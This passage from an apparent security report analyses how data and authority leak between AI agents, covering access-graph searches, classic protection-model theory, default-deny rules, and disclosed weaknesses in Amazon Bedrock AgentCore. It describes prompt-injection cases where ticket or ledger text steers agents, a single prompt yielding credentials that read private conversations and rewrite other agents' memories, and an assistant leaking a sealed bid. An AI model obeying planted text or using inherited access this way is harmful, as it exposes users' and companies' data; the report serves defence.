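The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recognise the main problem. They call traditional component-level analysis insufficient, because risks often emerge from interactions between components. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. Several of their other recommendations would help to expose indirect paths:

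- keep one unified audit log of all exchanges between agents;
- compare the register of approved agents with the agents that are actually running;
- record the chain of grants whenever an agent delegates;
- evaluate agents with and without other agents present, and attack several of them together in tests.

In their guidance, the agencies do not ask assessors to list, for each protected asset, every agent that could obtain its contents through another agent. A careful systems analysis could produce that list, but an organisation could follow most of the recommendations without producing it. The confused-deputy examples all involve someone manipulating an agent, so a leak between two helpful agents, like the one that gave Alex the supplier's sealed bid, gets much less attention. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a company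 that complied would not let an agent read payroll. However, Reid and colleagues list deployments that already go beyond such tasks, including agents that resolve insurance claims.

For requests between agents, a report that the Australian AI Safety Institute released in August 2026 treats the confused deputy as a failure of authorisation. It recommends narrowing authority at each delegation and checking it again at every privileged action. For leaks, it recommends adversarial tests that examine handoffs, intermediate results and writes to memory across the whole system, which would include some copies of data in shared places. It also suggests a graph of how information flows between agents, mainly to help people oversee a running system. The report offers no procedure for finding every route to an asset before deployment. It says that the field still needs methods and standards for evaluating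 multi-agent systems, and that it is hard even to decide where the system under test ends.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released one for agentic applications in December 2025. Its third entry, ASI03, is about identity and privilege abuse, which the security vendor Aikido says includes privileges passed between agents, delegation without limits on scope, and confused deputies. Astrix's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10 Just Dropped* also includes the exploitation of trust between agents. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) notes that a separate entry, ASI07, covers insecure communication between agents. An assessor who works from the list will therefore at least raise the subject of delegation between agents.

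Aikido's remedies for ASI03 are short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, authorisation of every action, and a separate identity for each agent. The finance agent could satisfy all of these and still leak payroll data. It has its own identity, a fresh credential and access only to the table its work requires, and the database authorises every query. The remedies prevent the leak only if "the task" means the planning agent's request rather than the finance agent's general job, and an assessor with a checklist could easily take it to mean the general job. Notes in a shared folder are also hard to place under ASI03, since no privilege passes from one agent to another.

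The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. As of October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists multi-agent systems among five proposed uses. The only draft it links is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, so assessors have no multi-agent overlay to apply yet. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports that a NIST centre has also proposed a demonstration project on identifying agents, delegating to them, authorising them and logging what they do. If carried out, that project would address the gap in the logs.

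### How much of this anyone has measured

*Delegation Without Trust* comes closest to measuring the missing controls. It sets out eight requirements for delegation between agents, such as tracing each agent's authority back to a person and never letting that authority widen along the way, and checks what four widely used products provide by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, met none of the requirements. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met some. For example, it ties each credential to one server, but it does not narrow authority from one agent to the next.

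For these results, the authors ran LangGraph with a script in place of the language model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill the gap, but they cite a separate audit of an overlapping set of frameworks that reached a similar conclusion, and the absence of a feature is fairly easy to verify. The results apply to default configurations. Developers can add the missing controls, and the authors did not count how many do.

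*Delegation Without Trust* also cites a study of 7,973 live MCP servers. Over 40 per cent exposed their tools without authentication, and the researchers found at least one authentication flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested that used OAuth, a common authorisation standard. A competent penetration test should find these failures of direct access control. The failures make indirect paths worse, because anyone who can connect to such a server may be able to use whatever it can reach, but the figures don't show how often assessors overlook those paths.

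Researchers compare agents using standard tests called benchmarks. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) examined ten benchmarks of agent security and found that none tested whether an agent's use of tools exceeded its declared scope, because none gave agents a declared set of permissions. None tested what happens when somebody revokes a permission, or whether the audit records were complete. The benchmarks mostly measured how often attacks succeeded and whether the agents could still do their ordinary work, so a good score on all ten doesn't show that an agent respects limits on its authority. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues more generally that benchmarks concentrate on capability and neglect failures such as authority drifting as agents delegate.

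That review dates from March 2026, and researchers have begun to fill the gap. *MasDrift* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a user's limits still hold when agents delegate an ordinary task. Choi and colleagues list other benchmarks on excessive privileges and on access to shared memory. Naik and colleagues' experiments and Ma and colleagues' simulations also gave different parties separate permissions. However, all of these systems were constructed, and none of the studies gave professional assessors a system with a known indirect path and counted how many found it.

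The evidence that ordinary assessments miss these paths is therefore mostly reasoning about how the checks work, supported by a few demonstrations. That reasoning is strong for access reviews and vulnerability scans, which do not examine what one agent will tell another. It is weaker for penetration tests, since a good tester with a broad enough assignment might well try asking the finance agent. Vendors tend to write with more confidence. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* says that incidents in 2026 have "repeatedly shown" how one inherited token extends an agent's reach, but the same passage goes on to promote the company's own product. Reid and colleagues find real-world data on agent failures scarce, partly because the public databases record harms only after they become public. A leak in which every log entry looks legitimate is unlikely to become public, so those databases would probably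 miss it.

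## Mapping every path to a protected asset

A company can find its indirect paths before a leak by drawing an access graph, a map of agents, services and assets whose arrows show which ones can call, read from or write to which others. The map also makes testing more manageable, because testers can skip any chain of agents with a missing connection.

### Working backwards from the asset

Most of a company's agents and services have nothing to do with payroll, so starting at payroll and tracing back only the connections that lead to it saves work.

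1. List every identity that can use the asset. The access list supplies most of them. Backups, exports and search indexes hold copies of the data and have access lists of their own. If several programs share an account, list them all.
2. For each identity, find everyone who can make it act. This includes agents that can call it, people who can start it or edit its settings, and anyone who can write text that it will read.
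3. Find everyone who can read what it produces, such as replies, tickets, files, log entries and stored memories.
4. Add all of these parties to the list, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new one until a round adds nobody.

These steps cover all four routes described earlier. Anyone not on the finished list has no path to the asset through any connection on the map.

Step 3 is hard to do from logs alone. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) traced protected values through seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool results, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and files the agents produced. Only messages between agents and reads from shared memory identified a recipient. For the other channels, someone has to look up who has access to the place where the content ends up.

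### Authority and information

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can go. Databases, inboxes and other tools belong in both, because an agent needs authority to use them and their contents then flow back to the agent.

An access graph therefore needs authority arrows, which run from a party to whatever it can make act, and information arrows, which run from a source of content to whoever can receive it. An ordinary call usually creates one of each, since the caller makes another agent act and gets an answer back. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes a graph that software builds while the agents run, adding an arrow from a tool to the agent each time the tool returns a result.

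One kind of arrow often exists without the other. An agent that searches a log receives any salaries recorded there but can't make the finance agent look up more, so a map with only authority arrows would miss it. A clerk who can start the monthly payment run but never sees its output can cause payments without learning anyone's pay, and a map with only information arrows would miss the clerk.

Language models complicate this because text that an agent reads can steer it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei, 2026) lists seven ways agents break the assumptions of access control, one of which is that context can inform an agent's decisions without carrying any authority. It is therefore prudent to draw an authority arrow to an agent from anyone who can write text it reads.

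The procedure above follows both kinds of arrow, so its list can include someone who can steer an agent but gets no information back. To find out who can read payroll, the company should also check whether information arrows run all the way from payroll to each person on the list.

### The search and its cost

A short program can carry out the procedure once somebody has recorded the arrows:

```
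reached = every identity that can use the asset
queue   = the same identities
while queue is not empty:
    take the next party Y from queue
    for each X that can call Y, instruct Y or read Y's output:
        if X is not in reached:
            add X to reached and to queue
            record that X was added because of Y
```

Each party joins the queue at most once, and the program looks at each arrow at most once, when it processes the party that the arrow points to. The running time therefore grows with the number of nodes (n) plus the number of arrows (m), or O(n + m). Even with 1,000 parties and all 999,000 possible connections between them, an ordinary laptop would finish in seconds. The last line of the program lets an assessor trace a shortest path from any party to the asset.

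The program finds everyone who has a path, but it doesn't list every path. Listing them all would be a mistake because there can be too many. If six agents can all call one another, there are 65 routes between a given pair that visit no agent twice. With twenty agents, there are about 17 quadrillion. Removing a connection and running the search again makes more sense than closing routes one at a time.

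Some companies already have part of the map in their authorization systems. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes systems, such as Google's Zanzibar, that store permissions as a graph and search it to decide each request. For example, a user may be allowed to open a document because she belongs to a group that owns the folder containing it. Such a system can supply many of the authority arrows, but it doesn't record communication between agents.

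### Six agents and one payroll table

Suppose a company has six agents, called Support, Orchestrator, Finance, Coding, Research and Scheduling. It also has two shared services, a code runner and a log search. The payroll access list includes Finance, which prepares the accounts, and the code runner, which somebody once used for a payroll report. Support passes difficult questions to Orchestrator, which can ask Finance. Coding uses the code runner to test programs. The platform logs all of Finance's answers, including those to the accounts staff, and Research can search the log. Scheduling only manages calendars.

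The search starts with Finance and the code runner. The first round adds Orchestrator, which can call Finance; Coding, which can use the runner; and the log, which receives Finance's answers. The second round adds Support, which can call Orchestrator, and Research, which can read the log. The third round adds nothing. The access list includes only one of the six agents, but five can obtain salaries.

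Even five is too low if the platform permits more than the company configured. With six agents, each able to call the other five, there are 30 possible calls. If the platform permits all of them, Scheduling can ask Finance for salaries too, although nobody has ever had a reason to connect the two. The company can bring the number down with four changes, each of which keeps the ones before it:

| Situation | Agents that can obtain individual salaries | Number |
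|---|---|---|
| Payroll's access list | Finance | 1 |
| Configured connections | Support, Orchestrator, Finance, Coding, Research | 5 |
| Platform permits all 30 calls | All six | 6 |
| Allow only Support to Orchestrator and Orchestrator to Finance | Support, Orchestrator, Finance, Coding, Research | 5 |
| Take payroll away from the common code runner | Support, Orchestrator, Finance, Research | 4 |
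| Filter log results by what each reader may see | Support, Orchestrator, Finance | 3 |
| Replace free-form requests to Finance with one company-wide total | Finance | 1 |

Support and Orchestrator can still learn the total wage bill, which is all this company's other agents need from payroll. A company whose managers need the cost of a weekend shift would have to allow more detailed totals. With only a company-wide total, an agent can no longer choose a team and compare its total with and without one colleague, but it can still compare totals over time. If one person joins between two totals and nobody else's pay changes, the difference is that person's pay.

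How much a change achieves depends on which other paths are open. While the platform permits all 30 calls, removing the code runner's access to payroll doesn't lower the count, because Coding can call Finance. Filtering the log or limiting Finance to a total doesn't lower it either, because every agent can still call Coding and get salaries through the runner. A company that tried one of these changes and reran the search might wrongly conclude that the change was useless.

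If the other three changes all hold, only one agent can reach the salaries, even without restricting calls between agents. Restricting the calls is still worthwhile because it limits the damage when one of those changes fails. If somebody restores the code runner's access to payroll a year later and calls are restricted, only Coding regains access to the salaries. Without the restriction, all six agents can reach them again, since any of them can call Coding.

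### Adding an outsider

Now suppose customers can write tickets that Support reads and answers. A customer has no account on the agent platform, but gets an authority arrow to Support because the text of a ticket might steer Support. Support's reply adds an information arrow back to the customer. The customer can therefore obtain whatever Support can, which includes salaries under the configured connections.

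Restricting agent calls, taking payroll away from the code runner and filtering the log all leave this path open, because it uses only connections that the company decided to keep. Limiting Finance to a company-wide total protects the salaries, but the customer may still get the total. The company may be happy for its own agents to know its wage bill but not for its customers to know it, so it should treat the total as a protected asset too and search separately for paths to it. That search would show that when Support works on customers' tickets, it needs to lose its connection to Orchestrator, or at least the ability to get the total through Orchestrator.

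If Support couldn't reply to customers, customers might still be able to make agents act, but they couldn't read the results without another return channel. In the ServiceNow case, that channel was the ticket, which the record-management agent could edit and the user could open.

A customer's text can also reach agents that send the customer no data. While Finance still accepts free-form requests, it might repeat some of the customer's text in its answer. The platform would write that answer to the log, where Research might read it and treat the text as an instruction. The map should therefore also have an authority arrow from the customer to Research, although Research sends nothing back.

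### What theory says can be computed

The search assumes that the arrows don't change. But agents and people create files, start other agents and grant permissions, so a company might also want to know whether anyone could ever gain a path. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

Harrison and colleagues represent a system as a table of rights, with a row for each party and a column for each resource, and a set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out fixed steps that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a party or resource. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. A table is trivially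 unsafe if an owner can give the right away, so they suggest removing the parties trusted not to do this before checking for safety.

One of their examples is close to the payroll case. A party with an "indirect" right over a second party can read any file the second party can read. The command that allows this adds a read right to the first party's row and immediately deletes it. The table is the same before and after, but they still count this as a leak because the file's contents can move while the right exists.

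The proof shows that a table of rights can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a party, which owns the party for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that its party holds over itself. The party for the cell being read also holds a right that represents the machine's current state. The commands change these rights just as the machine would change its tape, and create a new party whenever the machine needs more tape. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every table whether a right will leak. Tripunitara and Li later reported two errors in the paper, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman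 Revisited*, but neither is in this proof.

Harrison and colleagues stress that it is still possible to settle the question for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. If no command can create anything, an algorithm can always settle it, although it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. A company can therefore make the question easier to settle by limiting how its permissions may change, for example by not letting agents grant them.

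*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, goes further. It argues that an agent with memory and tools can perform any computation, so predicting whether it will take a particular sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. It concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance. This doesn't seem right, at least for reach. If Scheduling has no direct or indirect connection to payroll, it can't obtain salaries, however unpredictable the other agents are. Predicting behaviour is necessary only to show that an existing path is harmless.

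Theory also offers a more encouraging result from 1976. As *Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, recounts, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that year in which the safety question takes time proportional to the size of the system. This is the take-grant model, which allows rights to change only through four rules:

- **Take:** a party with the take right over something can acquire any right that it holds.
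- **Grant:** a party with the grant right over something can give it any right that the party itself holds.
- **Create:** a party can make a new party or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a party can give up a right.

Under these rules, a permission to grant rights appears to work in one direction but can work in both if both agents cooperate. Suppose agent A may grant rights to agent C but may not take any from it, and C can read payroll. A can create a new object, such as a folder, and grant C the right to put rights into it. C puts its right to read payroll there, and A takes that right out. A company that maps these permissions should therefore be cautious about treating them as one-way.

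The take-grant rules describe how rights move. Nobody ever gives Research the right to read payroll, so the rules would not show that Research can learn salaries from the log. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) extends the model to cover such cases. It distinguishes *de jure* acquisition, in which a party uses its own right to get information, from *de facto* acquisition, in which the party gets the information with or without such a right, usually because others help. In the paper's example, Charlie copies a file into a mailbox he shares with Baker, who is not allowed to read the original.

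They add four rules for information, each of which draws a dotted arrow to show that one party could read from another:

- **Post:** one party writes to a place that another reads.
- **Pass:** a party reads from one place and writes what it finds to another.
- **Spy:** a party reads from a second party, which reads from a third place.
- **Find:** one party writes to a second, which writes to a third place.

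Two of these rules are enough to connect Research to payroll. Finance writes to the log and Research reads it, so *post* adds a dotted arrow from Research to Finance. Finance reads payroll, so *spy* then adds a dotted arrow from Research to payroll.

Bishop and Snyder proved that information can travel between two points under these rules exactly when a chain of read and write permissions connects them, with each permission pointing the right way and an active party to perform each step. Two adjacent files break the chain, because neither can copy itself into the other. A breadth-first search like the one above can test for such a chain in linear time. They also proved that the test remains linear when both rights and information can move, so a company whose system follows these rules can account for agents that pass on permissions as well as data.

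They assume that everyone cooperates perfectly, which they call prudent but perhaps not very realistic. They suggest refining this by counting the parties that would have to cooperate, since many parties would be harder to enlist. A high count is probably less reassuring when the parties are AI agents. In the simulation in which Alex learned a supplier's sealed bid, the assistant nearly always passed on the restricted information it received without anyone having to enlist it.

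### Connections missing from the map

The guarantee that everyone off the list has no path depends on a complete map, and a company may not know about all of its agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents in their organisations in the past year, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent said they were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which sells products for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Finding unknown agents is also partly a sign that the search for them is working. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents, while 32 per cent relied on records that were not real-time. TechInformed reports that the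 Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from a trusted registry. This at least keeps unknown agents out of the services that enforce the rule.

Some connections don't appear in the program code either. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) gives the example of one tool that writes files and another that executes commands. Neither tool calls the other, so ordinary analysis finds no connection even with the complete source code. But a model can use the first tool and then the second, and the file carries content between them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) finds a related gap in CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used tools for tracing data through code. Both treat a model's output as opaque, so they lose track of data that passes through it. The safest approach is to assume that an agent may pass anything it can read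 to any place it can write to and any tool it can call.

Agents can also form connections after the map is drawn. Ibrahim and Li point out that an agent can discover others while it runs, so designers can't set the system's boundary in advance. If a platform allows discovery, the map needs an arrow to every agent that could be discovered, even if no one has used the connection.

A connection may also give wider access than its settings suggest when a check fails. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a company's production platform where a gateway was supposed to confine each user's session to one workspace. When the gateway failed to link a session to the workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, and the user's later requests could reach resources outside the workspace. Another part of the platform reported that the user had entered the workspace successfully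 even when this link had failed. A map based on the settings would have shown the user confined to the workspace. The engineers fixed the gateway by making such requests fail. Someone drawing a map should therefore check what each connection does when its check fails, and show the wider access unless the connection refuses the request.

### Arrows that carry only harmless data

A map can also overstate reach. Suppose Finance tells Scheduling the date of the next payday. The search would list Scheduling as having a path to payroll, although Scheduling receives only a date. If a map contains many paths like this, people may spend time closing the wrong ones or stop taking the map seriously.

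*AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how many mapped paths are real. The researchers built graphs of five widely used open-source agents for software development and searched them for paths from an outside input to a dangerous operation. On average, they found 14 candidate paths per agent and confirmed 8.8 of them, or 63 per cent, by running the agent. The rest may be harmless, but the tests may have failed to trigger some real ones. These paths lie within single agents, so the proportion could be quite different for paths between agents.

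Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiments show that the number of arrows on a map is a poor guide to how often data leaks. They ran the same 485 scenarios with agents connected in different ways. A protected value appeared somewhere it shouldn't in about 61 to 63 per cent of scenarios whatever the arrangement, but the arrangement affected who received it. For three arrangements of seven agents, they counted how often a value reached an agent that was not in the original two-agent version. In ordinary use, this happened in 35 per cent of scenarios when one coordinator was connected to six workers and in 50 per cent with a two-level hierarchy, although both arrangements have six links. It happened in 44 per cent when all seven agents were connected to one another, with 21 links. With the arrangement held fixed, changing the software framework changed the amount of leakage by a factor of 150. A map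 can therefore show which agents might receive salaries, but a company has to test its own system to learn how often they do.

Labeling each arrow with the most revealing data it can carry lets the company run the search separately for individual salaries, team totals and the company-wide total, following only the arrows that can carry each. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) applies a similar idea to computer networks. Its algorithm checks whether an opponent could pass data improperly across a network of individually accredited computers without defeating any single computer rated high enough to guard that data. For C computers, L links and D classes of data ranked by sensitivity, the algorithm takes O(CD² + LD) time, so tracking the classes doesn't make the search impractical.

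A label should show a limit only if something other than the model following its instructions enforces it. If Finance can send Scheduling only the contents of a single date field, the label "date only" is justified. If Finance can send any text but is instructed to mention only the date, the arrow should keep the label "individual salaries".

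## Blocking agent-to-agent calls by default

Some connections on an access graph exist only because the platform permits them, like the one from Scheduling to Finance in the six-agent company. Lateral default-deny removes these connections by preventing any agent from calling or discovering another unless somebody has expressly allowed that connection. ("Lateral" comes from network security, where lateral movement means an intruder moving between machines inside a network.) Under this rule, Support can call Orchestrator, Orchestrator can call Finance, and the platform refuses the other 28 possible calls.

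The default matters most when an agent is added. A seventh agent adds twelve possible calls, one to and one from each of the existing six. If the platform allows them all, somebody has to notice which ones are dangerous. If it blocks them all, the new agent starts with no connections, and forgetting to allow one it needs causes a task to fail. People report failed tasks, but they are unlikely to report a leak in which every call succeeded.

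### Where the rule applies

The company can apply the rule to network connections, permission to invoke an agent, discovery, and the kinds of request an agent accepts.

At the network level, a firewall lets Orchestrator's machine connect to Finance's machine and refuses connections from the other agents. This works if each agent has its own network address. But many agents run on a common platform and call one another through the platform's address. Every call then has the same destination, so the firewall can't permit calls to Research while blocking calls to Finance.

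Permission to invoke an agent depends instead on the caller's identity. Finance gets its own access list, which contains only Orchestrator, and the platform checks each caller against it. The platform has to authenticate the caller because an agent could put any name in a message.

Agents discover each other through machine-readable descriptions of what they can do. *SoK* gives the example of "agent cards" in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. Under default-deny, Scheduling can search for an agent that has pay information and find nothing. This also protects the searching agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) points out that authentication doesn't stop an agent with a valid identity from exaggerating its abilities, which could attract requests that should have gone to other agents. Hiding an agent isn't enough by itself, though, because its name may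 appear in a document or log.

Finance can also limit the requests it accepts. For example, it might accept only a form with a team, a date and a number of hours, and return a single amount. Ordinary software rejects anything else before it reaches the model. Because the form has no free-text field, it leaves little room for planted instructions.

Blocking calls at one level is rarely enough. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, recommends denying them by default both in the network and in the harness, the software that runs the model and makes its calls. The harness can distinguish a read from an update and check the details of a request, but it only checks calls that pass through it. An agent that can run code might open its own connection, which only a network control would stop. The network control can usually identify where traffic is going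 but not what the request would do. Because the two controls fail in different ways, a bug in one need not let a call through.

### A rule for one connection

Suppose managers need to know what a weekend shift would cost. The company could allow the connection from Orchestrator to Finance with a rule like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Caller | Orchestrator |
| Callee | Finance |
| Operation | Return the total cost of a proposed shift for one existing team |
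| Data class | Team totals, never individual pay |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Owner | Head of payroll |

The operation refers to an existing team so that Orchestrator can't define a team that leaves out one colleague and compare the totals to work out that colleague's figure. The software in front of Finance has to enforce the data class. The owner is whoever is responsible for the data, rather than for the agent requesting it, because developers who need a connection to finish their project are probably the wrong people to decide whether it should exist. The expiry date makes someone reconsider the connection even if nothing has gone wrong.

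Silverlock suggests using records of past activity to keep such rules up to date. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it, and if tasks keep failing for lack of one, it proposes adding it. A person decides in both cases, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

### Two disclosures about Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

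The best evidence for changing the default comes from Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud. Each agent runs under a role, a set of permissions in the customer's account. Amazon's starter toolkit could create this role automatically. Ori Hadad of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what the automatic role permitted. Unit 42 reported the results to Amazon in November 2025, and Hadad published them in April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

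For several kinds of resource, the role covered everything in the account, not just what the agent needed. Any agent with the role could invoke any other agent, including one with higher privileges, and could read and alter other agents' memories. It could download any container image (a packaged copy of a program and its files), including images unrelated to agents. It could also use every code interpreter, a service that runs programs for agents. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent that used another agent's interpreter acted with that interpreter's permissions.

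The main obstacle to reading another agent's memory was learning the memory's identifier. Unit 42 found one inside a container image that the same role could download. Amazon told Unit 42 that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a repeatable test of the weakness with two agents in one account, and says users should now replace the starter toolkit with a newer command-line tool.

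In October 2026, a second company, Zenity, published a related finding under the name AgentCorruption. Its headline was that one prompt could take over every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. As Cornelißen recounts in *AgentCorruption* (2026), anyone who could chat with a single public-facing agent could obtain temporary credentials for its role, and the credentials also worked outside Amazon's platform. The default role did the rest:

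| What the default role permitted | What Zenity's researchers could do |
|---|---|
| Listing log groups | Find every agent and memory in the region |
| Invoking any agent | Call internal agents that were never meant to be public |
| Reading any agent's stored sessions | Read users' private conversations |
| Adding and deleting memory entries | Change how other agents behaved later |
| Downloading any container image | Obtain other agents' source code |
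| Retrieving stored secrets | Obtain keys to outside services |

The changes to memory are the most worrying because they outlast the stolen credentials, which expire within hours. Employees keep using what looks like the company's familiar agent.

Each AgentCore agent runs in its own small virtual machine. The role let the researchers reach another agent's data through Amazon's own services, without breaking into that agent's machine. A permission meant for logs also let them list the agents.

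Zenity reported the access to credentials in December 2025 and the broad role in January 2026. Cornelißen gives Zenity's timeline of what followed. Amazon made the credentials harder to obtain in February and closed the credentials report as "informative" in April. The role's permissions were unchanged in late June, but by 29 September it no longer permitted invoking other agents, reading private conversations or retrieving secrets. Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, and its spokesperson called the behaviour "expected and documented".

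Amazon has a point, since it told customers in its documentation to write a narrower role before putting agents to real use. Both research groups also belong to companies that sell protection for agents, and neither disclosure shows how many customers kept the default. But the new, narrower default also protects customers who didn't read the warning. It may not help companies that deployed agents earlier, and they should check their existing roles, since changing a default usually leaves those as they were.

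The role's permissions mattered more than how the attacker got in. Cornelißen notes that a narrow role for each agent would have confined the damage to the public-facing agent. Narrow roles therefore also limit the harm if attackers find another way to steal credentials, as they probably will. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports separate flaws in AgentCore's developer software.

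Other platforms have had similar problems. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's platform for building agents, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in its project. *Delegation Without Trust* examined four threats against a system modelled on common practice, and all four succeeded. Every agent and tool in that system received the same broad credential, and the model's reasoning determined what was permitted.

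A rule that limits which agents a given agent may call also requires each agent to have its own identity. Amazon previewed per-agent identities in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*.

### Groups, brokers and temporary connections

Writing a rule for every connection is tedious, so a company may prefer to group agents by task and let each agent call only others in its group. Dividing twenty agents into four groups of five reduces the number of permitted one-way connections from 380 to 80.

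The drawback is that every member of a group can obtain whatever any other member can. Suppose the six-agent company puts Support, Orchestrator and Finance in one group and Coding, Research and Scheduling in another. This permits only 12 of the 30 calls, yet all six agents can still obtain salaries. Scheduling can no longer call Finance, but it can call Coding, which can get salaries through the code runner. Allowing only the two necessary connections would have prevented Scheduling from obtaining them.

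It therefore makes sense to group agents by what they may see as well as by task, and to leave an agent like Finance outside any group, with a separate rule for each caller. Groups that a platform forms for convenience, as Now Assist does when it puts agents on the same chat assistant into one team, don't provide this protection. Some systems use what *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* calls a broadcast layout rather than a peer-to-peer one. Every message then goes to the whole group, so restricting who may call whom within it achieves nothing.

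A broker is a service that handles every call between agents and refuses any call that no rule allows. The company can change its rules in one place and keep a log that names both the caller and the callee, which would have been useful in the payroll case. AgentCore already has a central gateway for tools, which Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes as a registry that many agents in an organisation can share. A registry like this supports default-deny only if each agent can find just the entries it is allowed to use.

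A broker is an attractive target because it can reach every agent. It has to refuse calls whenever it can't read its rules. It should also be conventional software. If a language model judged whether each call seemed reasonable, a well-written request might get a call approved that should be refused. Silverlock expects that people asked to approve every call would start approving without reading. He compares this to User Account Control in Windows, which asked for confirmation so often that users began ignoring its prompts. He would instead have people approve new or changed task definitions and a few high-risk actions.

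Connections can also be limited to a single task. If Orchestrator needs Finance for ten minutes three times a day, a temporary connection is open for about 2 per cent of the time. A stolen credential soon stops working, and an agent working on something else has no connection to misuse. Temporary connections help less against planted text, which often arrives in the material for the task that needs the connection. Closing a connection also doesn't undo what happened while it was open, such as a change to an agent's memory.

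### Open discovery and flexible teamwork

Default-deny may seem to give up much of what makes agents useful. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list in advance every other agent it might need. If getting a new rule takes a week, employees will copy the data across themselves. The loss could be larger between organisations. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues for agents that let separate services work together, and warns that website owners may ban agents altogether if they have no good way to limit them.

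But the same paper also proposes limits on access. Each agent would have a signed document stating which services it may contact, how often, and whether it may delegate, and software would check every action against the document before carrying it out. This is fairly close to default-deny with a quick way to get permission. The paper's concern about bans also supports such limits, because an owner who can admit an agent for one purpose has less reason to ban all agents.

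A company can use a single group rule to let agents with no path to a protected asset discover and call one another freely, provided that nobody later connects one of them to an agent that has such a path. The access graph shows which agents qualify, and they may be the majority in many companies.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) instead lets agents exchange messages freely, but a message gives the recipient no new authority. Every tool call needs a capability, which the system issues to a specific agent for a specific session. A parent agent can pass on only a reduced part of its authority, and agents outside that line of delegation can't use it. Scheduling could then message Finance but couldn't use Finance's payroll capability.

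This seems to work well against actions such as payments or deletions that an agent might attempt with another agent's authority, but it is weaker at protecting secrets. Finance could still read payroll with its own capability and put the salaries in a message, because *AGENTCAP* lets agents share information. Agents can therefore talk freely and safely only if they are all allowed to know the same things, unless something else limits what Finance reads or sends.

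### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare's design attaches permissions to a task rather than to an agent. Somebody first writes a template that lists what the task may do. For example, a reconciliation job may read certain tables and post to a certain channel. When the task starts, the system limits it to actions that are allowed by the template, the authority of whoever started the task, the authority of the agent service, and the resource owner's rules. The task's credential expires by the time the task ends and works only with a key that the model never receives.

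Permissions can shrink further while the task runs, through a mechanism that Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In his example, a nightly job collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. The job is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the confidential report arrives, the system closes the connections to the processor and its support desk before the harness shows the report to the model. The agent then reads a ledger entry in which somebody has planted a request to send the account history to support. It tries to comply but fails because that connection is closed. The summary can't contain the account history either, because it has fixed fields for a status and some totals.

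A task can't regain a permission it has lost, so work that needs that permission must start as a new task. Any protected data passed to the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers them.

Silverlock reports no measurements, and Cloudflare sells network and computing services of the kind the design requires. He acknowledges that strict settings will also block harmless work and that the design assumes each task has one settled authority behind it. He does not think anyone can yet build complete access control for an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not, it is hard to say what an agent that has read the data for Alice may tell Bob. A finance agent that answers both accounts staff and other agents raises much the same problem. Running a separate task for each requester avoids it, but the tasks can then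 share less.

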